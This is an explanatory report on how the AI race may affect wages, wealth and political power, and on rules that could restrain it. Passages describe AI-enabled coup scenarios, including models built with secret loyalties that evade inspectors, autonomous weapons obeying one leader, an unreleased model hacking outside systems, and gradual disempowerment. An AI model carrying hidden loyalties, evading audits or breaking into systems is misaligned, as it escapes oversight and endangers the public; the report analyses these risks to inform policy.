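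In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as tasks of different complexity, with machines gradually learning to do more complex ones. Wages may rise forever if people always have enough harder tasks to move to, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex a task people can do and machines reach it. Wages can also fall before that point if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them. The optimistic and pessimistic forecasts therefore depend on an assumption about human abilities that nobody can yet check. Powerful AI would, by definition, be close to the limit for cognitive work, although much physical work might remain.

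Barr also describes evidence that AI helps workers. In one experiment, college-educated professionals who used AI finished writing assignments 40% faster, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most, which narrowed the gap between them and their colleagues. He compares AI to spreadsheets, which took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. But the experiment measured output, not pay, and an employer can keep the gain. The comparison with spreadsheets also holds only if the rest of the job still needs a person, and powerful AI would change that.

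### What the latest figures show

The labor share in US businesses outside farming was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the same quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income that the whole economy generates. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which this second measure was below half.

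Most of the long decline happened before today's AI. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). So roughly 7 to 10 points of the 11-point fall came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

AI may have contributed to the labor share's latest drop, of one point in the first three quarters of 2026, but the labor share alone doesn't show how. It falls when a company replaces a clerk with software, but also when Nvidia earns a larger profit on each chip and nobody loses a job. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in a year, but the Bureau does not report how much of that increase came from AI.

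Productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay grew only 0.7% after inflation. The third quarter's annualized growth rate of 4.9% was the highest since 2020, but quarterly figures vary a lot. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. If AI were already replacing enough workers to explain the record-low labor share, output per hour should be growing much faster than its historical average.

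Employment has changed more visibly in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the group RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

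The 1.5 million is not a count of jobs lost to AI, and the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. AI is also unlikely to have started the decline in April 2023, when GPT-4 was only a month old and few companies had reorganized work around it. Other evidence in the report is more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

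Recent graduates are also having trouble. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates whose majors were most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries. Measuring exposure by major connects the losses to AI more closely than a national total can. It is still hard to separate the effect of AI from that of a slump in technology hiring, which would hurt computer science graduates in particular.

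*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, examines whether AI has affected wages. It follows 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and uses records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify those with the most AI use. In these high-use occupations, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that companies are keeping the productivity gains by holding down pay. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners had no significant decline.

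If that is right, the hope that AI will mainly squeeze high salaries looks doubtful. But low-paid workers had won unusually large raises in the labor shortage after the pandemic. A slowdown in those raises could look like an effect of AI if it was sharper in some occupations than in others. The estimated losses are also small so far. Edlich and Slok conservatively estimate that 5.8 million workers lose at least $28 billion a year in total. Americans earn roughly $15 trillion a year from work, so this is about 0.2% of labor income and would lower the labor share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

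In November, Barr saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, as quoted in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger ones.

AI's effect on wealth is much easier to see than its effect on wages. Anthropic came to the stock market at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and it would be worth very little without AI. Suppose the roughly 130 million American households owned all of it in the same proportions as they own wealth in general. Each household in the bottom half would have less than $700 of Anthropic, those in the top tenth would average $68,000, and those in the top tenth of a percent would have $1.7 million each. The real distribution is probably more unequal, because much of ordinary families' wealth is in their homes, and founders, employees and early investors hold large stakes in AI companies.

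These valuations, though, depend on profits that investors expect in the future. At 20 times annual profit, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies a profit of $75 billion a year, and Anthropic is still unprofitable. The new fortunes would shrink quickly if the companies never earned those profits. The companies take possible success seriously enough to warn about its effects. According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*, OpenAI wrote in April that AI could leave wealth and power more concentrated, and Amodei has warned that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society."

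### When does racing spread the gains?

So far, the race has been good for customers. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Its quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a developer typically keeps that position for only a few months. A monopolist would not have to cut its prices like this, so much of what could have been rent has gone to users.

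Using AI for a task can become more expensive even as the price of models falls. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much as before. The agent may well do a better job for the money, but a small business cannot assume that the most useful AI is getting cheaper.

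Some of the low prices may also be temporary. When a company loses money on its services, its investors are paying part of its customers' bills, which spreads wealth for as long as they are willing to continue. If they stop, weaker companies may close or be bought by stronger ones, and the survivors can raise prices unless customers can switch to newcomers or open-weight models.

In a standard economic model of contests, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, fierce competition uses up most of the prize before anyone wins it. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Three equal rivals competing for a prize worth $3 trillion would each spend about $670 billion, or $2 trillion altogether, leaving only a third of the prize as profit. With ten equal rivals, only a tenth would remain.

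Developers pay that money to chip designers, cloud providers, power companies and builders. Construction workers' wages spread the gains, but a payment to a supplier with 90% of its market moves the rent from one group of shareholders to another. A race between AI developers can therefore look competitive while their suppliers become extremely rich.

Whether the gains stay spread out depends mostly on what happens after one company gets ahead. If rivals catch up within months and customers can switch easily, the leader has to keep improving and cutting prices. But competition will not protect customers for long if a lead helps a company build its next model faster than anyone else can. The OECD brief cites search engines and social media, where competition faded as a few companies gained control of things that others needed. This has not happened in AI yet, but according to the brief, the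 risks will probably grow because some of the largest companies own the data centers, develop the models and sell the final products, and can favor themselves at each stage.

Even lasting competition would not protect people whose work AI replaces. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document. If only one AI company can do the job and it charges $90, the client saves $10 and the AI company receives most of the gain. If competition brings the price down to $5, the client saves $95. The translator loses the work either way, and at $5 she loses it sooner and from more clients. Her clients may pass the savings on to their customers through lower prices, or keep them as profit if they face little competition. Lower prices would help her as a consumer only if she still had an income.

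## How could the race concentrate political and military power?

Powerful AI could give its owner power directly, as well as through the influence that money buys. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, keep records and pay taxes, and those people could refuse. Their refusal would matter much less if machines could do the work. Some researchers worry that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country within months. Others expect ordinary people to lose influence gradually over many years, without anyone seizing power.

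### How a short lead could become a large one

A country that stays a fixed time ahead of another becomes proportionally larger only if growth itself speeds up. If two economies double every year and one is a year ahead, it stays twice as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate accelerating growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). A follower one unit of time behind on the same path makes every advance the leader made, but the leader is larger by a factor of e^(2t+1), which rises from about 20 at t = 1 to about 150 at t = 2.

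The gap between AI developers could widen in the same way once AI does their research. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) reports Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. In that case, a developer four months ahead would have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a 2019 model that was barely coherent.

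That estimate is one researcher's judgment, and some trends help developers who are behind. The compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so poorer developers could often match frontier abilities one or two years later. However, a year or two would be a long delay if progress were very fast.

A leader would still have to turn better AI into weapons, wealth or control of computer networks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most in fields where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least in those that need slow experiments. Hacking would probably come before new weapons because it needs no factories, and an unreleased OpenAI model has already broken into Hugging Face. A leader could also make a temporary advantage last peacefully, for example by buying scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others see their value.

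Courts and legislatures would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace. At that pace, a five-year antitrust case against an AI company would span fifty years' worth of technical change.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A very small group of soldiers can overthrow a government if the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson and colleagues cite Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops deposed the president in 1967, and Ghana, where ten soldiers carried out a coup in 1981. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If autonomous weapons obeyed one leader above everyone else, a property that Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, that leader could use them in a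 coup without first having to secure their loyalty.

Such weapons could be built without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, an army under threat from a rival power hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which takes priority. Amodei also fears that a drone army could obey unlawful orders that professional soldiers would be more likely to object to. He suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch, and wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States.

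Officials can refuse orders too. In 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. A president with obedient AI in those jobs would face no resignations. Governments also lack the staff to make full use of many of their legal powers. With cheap AI, a government could search every opponent's affairs for minor offenses.

AI systems could also be better than people at refusing unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law. Bribes and threats to family, which can sway a human officer, would not work on such a system. But in a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give opposite orders, and the system would have to decide which was lawful. It might also have less information about recent events than a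 human officer, which would make it easier to deceive.

A ruler can replace soldiers and officials with AI openly, and without having better AI than other countries. The danger depends mostly on the rules a government sets before it deploys these systems.

### Hidden loyalties and private armies

The head of an AI company has no army, so to gain military power he would need hidden control of someone else's forces or a force of his own. Davidson and colleagues describe AI with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its official owner but works for someone else. Once AI does most of a company's research, the chief executive could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to the systems the army buys.

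Building a secret loyalty into an AI model would be very hard today. It would take a lot of technical work by people who might reveal the plan, and the deceptive models researchers have trained so far are easy to catch. Inspectors would also have to miss the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. A plotter would therefore need to keep inspectors away from the data, or be so far ahead that no outsider had good enough tools.

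Building a private army is the only one of their military scenarios that could work even if the state's own forces remained human, but it also requires the largest lead. The company's AI would have to do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and its robots would have to make the weapons without human workers.

Factories and power stations are hard to hide, however, and Davidson and colleagues consider it less plausible that a chief executive would try to build up a force in secret from the start. Their scenario depends more on speed than on secrecy. The company builds a huge civilian industry in the open and starts making tiny armed drones only when the government tries to break up the company.

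A company might even take control by outgrowing the state, without using weapons or committing crimes. If it began by producing 1% of national output and doubled in size every year while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, it would produce half of national output after about seven years. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility without saying how plausible it is. A government with seven years' warning could tax the company, split it up or take it over, so the company would also need enough political influence to prevent that.

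### States that need their citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup, a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any plan to take power. Governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because governments need their work, taxes and military service. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

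Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and is considering a school program that costs $100 per pupil. If the program raises each pupil's lifetime earnings by $500, the government gets $150 back. If AI does most jobs and the program raises earnings by only $50, the government gets $15 back. A government that cared only about revenue would then reject the program.

The best evidence comes from rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. People who pay no taxes tend to participate less in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where the need for educated workers helped turn autocracies into democracies.

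Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a change in the government's source of income. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But votes count only if officials and soldiers respect the result, so voting would protect people less if AI had already replaced those officials and soldiers.

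*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people lose power, points out that they assume technical progress continues uninterrupted in the meantime. That assumption is doubtful in the most extreme scenarios, because companies might be unable to keep building data centers if supply chains and public order were breaking down.

Gradual disempowerment comes from competition itself and requires neither secrecy nor a leader who is far ahead. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a state with human officers may fear falling behind one with faster machines. More competitors would not solve this problem and could make it worse. People might not notice they were losing influence, because their incomes could rise at the same time.

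### Company money and the laws that govern companies

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then to use that influence to become richer. Amodei sees precedents in the American Gilded Age and the British East India Company, cases in which companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he called AI companies themselves the "next tier of risk." A month later, he said power in the industry had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident," according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026).

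The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of AI money's political influence. Most of the reported spending came from two networks of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. The other, Public First, favors regulation. The industry-backed groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections.

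Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked spending by two networks of AI super PACs for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. He lost in June. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

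AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, which had campaigned on the other side, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI laws had become much more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so the Republican candidates might have lost however much the industry spent.

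Bores's defeat is better evidence that money matters, although nobody knows whether he would have won without the spending. He told The Intercept that the spending had helped draw attention to AI. The sums were also small by the industry's standards, since $50.7 million is about one thirty-thousandth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. The disappointing results of such a small campaign are weak evidence of what much richer companies could achieve.

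Companies may get more lasting influence from their expertise. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in New York and California that require AI developers to be more open. In June, Anthropic published a proposal for a federal law on testing AI models and said it would back the proposal with substantial money. The rules would bind Anthropic too, so they are not simply self-serving. But lawmakers who depend on a developer to explain the technology may also accept its view of which risks matter. Davidson and colleagues warn that a leading developer could lobby for restrictions on its competitors in the name of national security. If it were far enough ahead, nobody outside the company could check its technical claims.

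### How 272 experts rated the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

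One of the risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits." The experts rated its severity at 3.47 out of 5 on average if companies and governments carried on as they were, just below the three highest risks, which all scored 3.49. They gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included this one, and only weapons and cyberattacks got more votes.

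The experts also estimated the risks if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 18% to 11% for power centralization and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive racing, a much larger proportional drop. One expert suggested that the difference may arise because the organizations building AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues caution that their study cannot explain why precautions seemed to help more with some risks than with others.

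The 18% covers economic inequality as well as concentrated power and is based on a broad definition of catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. A million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy would count as a catastrophe, but so would $100 billion in financial losses, about a third of a percent of what the United States produces in a year. Partly because the definition was so broad, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

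The panel may also have been unusually worried, because its members specialize in AI risks and chose to take part. Such specialists often give extreme events much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. The results are therefore more useful for comparing risks than for predicting catastrophes. The panel considered concentrated power about as serious as AI-enabled weapons.

### Would several rivals be safer than one leader?

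If several developers had equally good AI, a small group would find it much harder to take over a country, because the others could expose or resist it. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider a single frontier developer significantly more dangerous than several. Competitors have the skill to inspect a leader's models, and an army that buys from several companies does not depend on any one of them. But competitors protect people from some dangers much better than from others:

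| Danger | Lead required | Speed required | Secrecy required | Would more developers help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a private army | Very large | Months | High, unless it moves very fast | Yes, a great deal |
| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Enough to defeat inspectors | Several generations of models | Very high | Yes, if they can inspect it |
| A ruler has openly loyal AI forces | None | Any, but a crisis helps | None | Little, as the ruler can choose the most obedient supplier |
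| A state stops needing its citizens | None | Years or decades | None | No, and they could make it worse |
| Companies shape the law | None, only large profits | Years | Useful but not essential | Somewhat, if they want different laws |

Buying from several companies gives only partial protection, even against secret loyalties. If one of an army's three equal suppliers had built a secret loyalty into its AI systems, the plotter would control a third of the force. Some coups have needed far less, and the other two-thirds would have to intervene to stop this one.

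Several AI developers can protect people from concentrated power without racing each other. Racing may weaken that protection, because military competition encourages armies to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has settled whom the weapons should obey. The rising cost of training could also force developers out. Davidson and colleagues expected the number of developers at the frontier to shrink, though they acknowledged that cheap imitation, theft of models and higher profits could have the opposite effect. So far the number has not shrunk much, and the three leaders they named in April 2025 still lead.

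A joint state-led project could end the race within a country, but the same few people might then control the best AI, the army and the police. Davidson and colleagues warn that such a project could gain a lead of many years and leave no outside experts able to check its work. They advise governments to avoid one unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If a single project lowered the chance of an AI disaster by 10 percentage points but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 15, anyone who considered the two outcomes equally bad should prefer to keep several developers. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, and the case for a single project depends heavily on how dangerous the race is.

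Foreign rivals offer less protection than domestic ones against a would-be dictator. Chinese developers could not inspect the American army's robots, and leaders often use a foreign threat to justify emergency powers. But other powerful countries could stop a dictator in one country from ruling the rest.

Amodei's plan is for democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to their adversaries. A lead of several years would help protect democracies from foreign autocrats, but it would also make a coup in the leading country far more dangerous, because whoever seized power there might be able to dominate the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across several democracies and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, which would make it harder for one government to control the whole lead.

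## Which rules on AI development could restrain the race?

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to rivals that keep going. A rule that binds all of them removes that disadvantage. In the earlier example, a developer with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8 cut its safety level to 0.25 because a more careless rival could otherwise have overtaken it. If a law required everyone to keep a safety level of at least 0.85, the rival could no longer reduce safety enough to overtake the leader, so the leader could choose complete safety and still win. The risk of disaster would fall from 75% to zero.

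Existing rules are much weaker than that, and the strong ones are only proposals. Most of these rules and proposals address safety and do not cover who gets the gains from AI, although some would shift wealth or power indirectly.

| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Effect on wealth and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Training or releasing frontier models | The companies themselves | Almost none |
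| State transparency laws | Large developers | Mainly the size of the model and the company | State officials | More public information |
| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Offering a model, with extra duties for the largest | European Commission | Some European control, no share of profits |
| Anthropic's testing proposal | Developers of large models | Training compute | US government, using outside testers | Government power over releases |
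| Speed limit | Every frontier developer | Progress above the limit | Government inspectors | Depends on whether followers may catch up |
| Moratorium | Developers in the states that agree | Work toward superintelligence | Each state, with checks by the others | Delays gains and job losses alike |
| Joint project | Member states and their companies | Frontier training | The members, through control of chips | Members own the technology |

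### When would two companies slow down by themselves?

Companies might sometimes hold back without any rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two firms would do so if a disaster would end both firms' profits. Suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 15%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each loses 10 percentage points of profit growth from its own slower progress but regains 7.5 points because its rival is slower too. Each firm's net loss is then 2.5 points, compared with 10 for a firm that slows down alone.

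In this example, if getting ahead of safety research brings a chance of disaster below 2.5% a year, both firms race, even if they trust each other. Above 10%, an all-out race is unstable, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. Between 2.5% and 10%, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's own examples, a leader that slowed down while its rival raced on ended up only 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, but that was enough to make it race. A law would help most in such a case, since both firms would prefer that both slow down.

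However, the firms count only their own losses. If the danger were 2% a year, both would choose to race, and over a decade everyone else would face an 18% chance of disaster. Self-restraint therefore fails when the danger is small enough for shareholders to accept but far too large for the public.

Restraint also requires each firm to find out fairly soon if the other is cheating. With the same discount rate of 10% and danger of 3% a year, the firms could keep to a slow pace if each saw the other's progress within about 11 months. If the danger were 5% a year, they could tolerate a delay of nearly five years. AI companies' profits and capabilities can change much faster than this, so the real limits are probably shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff of METR, which tests AI models, inside the companies so that rivals learn about new capabilities before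 release.

### A promise without penalties

Executives of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

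The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who reports to the board could make such warnings harder to ignore. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audits, so the public and rival developers may never learn the results.

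The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan applied his model of three racing developers to it and concluded that it would not slow them down, because each would still gain as much as before from arriving early. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be limited because safer development makes speed less risky, and the developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. The same share of compute for safety under a common speed limit would reduce the risk to 4%.

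A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large achievement for a voluntary promise. Developers might also speed up less than the model predicts. If 25% of compute goes to safety and 75% to capability research, none is left to serve customers, which no company that needs revenue could accept. Gan leaves this revenue out of the developers' calculations. He also does not estimate how well the audits would work, which is the main thing we would need to know to judge the accord.

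None of the four layers concerns prices, profits or jobs. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives six of the industry's richest companies a forum for writing its rules. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord's commitments cover safety controls, not prices or output.

### Transparency laws and the fight over preemption

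California, New York and Illinois have gone further by requiring some disclosure. According to Amodei, this approach requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and to report critical safety incidents. California's law, SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

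A fine of $1 million is about a millionth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing, so these laws must work mainly through publicity. Customers, journalists and employees can compare what a company does with what it published. Rivals can also see that others are taking precautions, which matters if each takes them only because it expects the others to. But a developer can comply with a disclosure law by publishing a weak safety plan. California's law also sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is one small step toward sharing access to AI.

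The states acted because Congress had not. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and the White House wanted to stop the states from writing their own. The main dispute is now over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

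House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labor unions and consumer advocates objected, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. National audits would probably restrain developers more than state disclosure rules do. But three years is longer than Amodei expects powerful AI to take, so the states might be unable to respond when the technology is changing most.

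The president can't settle alone whether state AI laws stand. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override state laws by statute, but an executive order is not a statute. A court fight over Colorado's AI law will test how far the administration can go without Congress. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 could write a stronger national standard, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

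### Who could block a dangerous model?

The European Union already has stronger powers than any American state. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion. The heaviest duties apply to models that could pose risks across society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, could pose such risks.

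The Act binds American and Chinese companies when they offer models in Europe, so it partly answers the objection that rules only hold back domestic developers. But it cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas and selling it everywhere except Europe. Europeans would then lose access, while the company would keep most of its profits.

Anthropic proposed a similar power for the United States in June 2026. Under its plan, qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold. They would assess whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it could automate research that could make the other dangers worse. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei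 compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes.

A release gate weakens the race because a developer gains nothing by skipping precautions if the government will not let it sell the result. Testing delays would also do little harm to a developer's position if everyone had to wait equally long. In Gan's model, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the commercial prize, so delaying everyone by a month changes nobody's odds. But a developer that passed its tests quickly could still gain by rushing the next model. If the law covered only release to customers, a developer could also keep using a blocked model internally for research.

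Amodei himself raises the objection that regulators often lack the information they need. The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to control them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. He says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this in its own safety policy, where requirements of little value can take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are missed. A company can revise its policy in weeks, but a legislature may take years to revise a law. He therefore preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, but changed his mind once the dangers became clearer.

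Outside testers would give the government expertise it lacks, but they would depend on developers for access. If developers could also choose and pay them, testers would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis.

The compute threshold raises a similar problem. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments use compute because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it. He assumes that more capable models will keep needing more compute, and acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken the approach. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, then in two years a company will need only a ninth of the threshold to match a model that just reaches it today, and the new model will fall outside the rule unless the government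 lowers the threshold.

A president could use the power to block AI models to punish a company he disliked, so Amodei wants safeguards against political favoritism and would limit the power to the four named dangers. Because of that limit, the government could not, under this proposal, block a model for putting a million people out of work and making its owners enormously rich. Anthropic addresses job losses in a separate policy framework.

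### A speed limit for the frontier

Testing controls which models reach the public, but developers could still improve their models faster than anyone can make them safe. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In an open letter, more than 1,300 signatories also ask the US government to back international work on the tools that pacing would require.

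In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then does the same. The evaluators might matter as much as the speed limit, because the more closely its rivals followed the limit, the more a company would gain by secretly breaking it.

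A law would have to define speed, and the obvious definitions have weaknesses. Gan's common rule limits the share of compute that developers use for capability research. Halving that share from 50% to 25% lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to only 22, because compute keeps growing and a slower developer reaches each later stage with more compute. A limit of 10% would lengthen the period to about 28 months and leave a 52% chance of catastrophe. If the rule may delay the finish by at most a year, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 47%. To reduce it to 6%, developers would have to stop capability research almost entirely and take more than four extra years.

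A speed limit could protect or erode the leader's position, depending on how the limit is designed. If every developer had to cut its research by the same proportion, the leader would stay in front. If the law capped how capable any model could be, followers would keep improving until they reached the cap, and competition would then reduce the leader's excess profits. In the cooperative outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader waits while its rival catches up.

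This distinction helps to answer Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Whatever its motives, a leading company has an interest in a rule that freezes everyone's position. Its support for a cap that let others catch up would be more convincing, because such a cap would shrink its lead.

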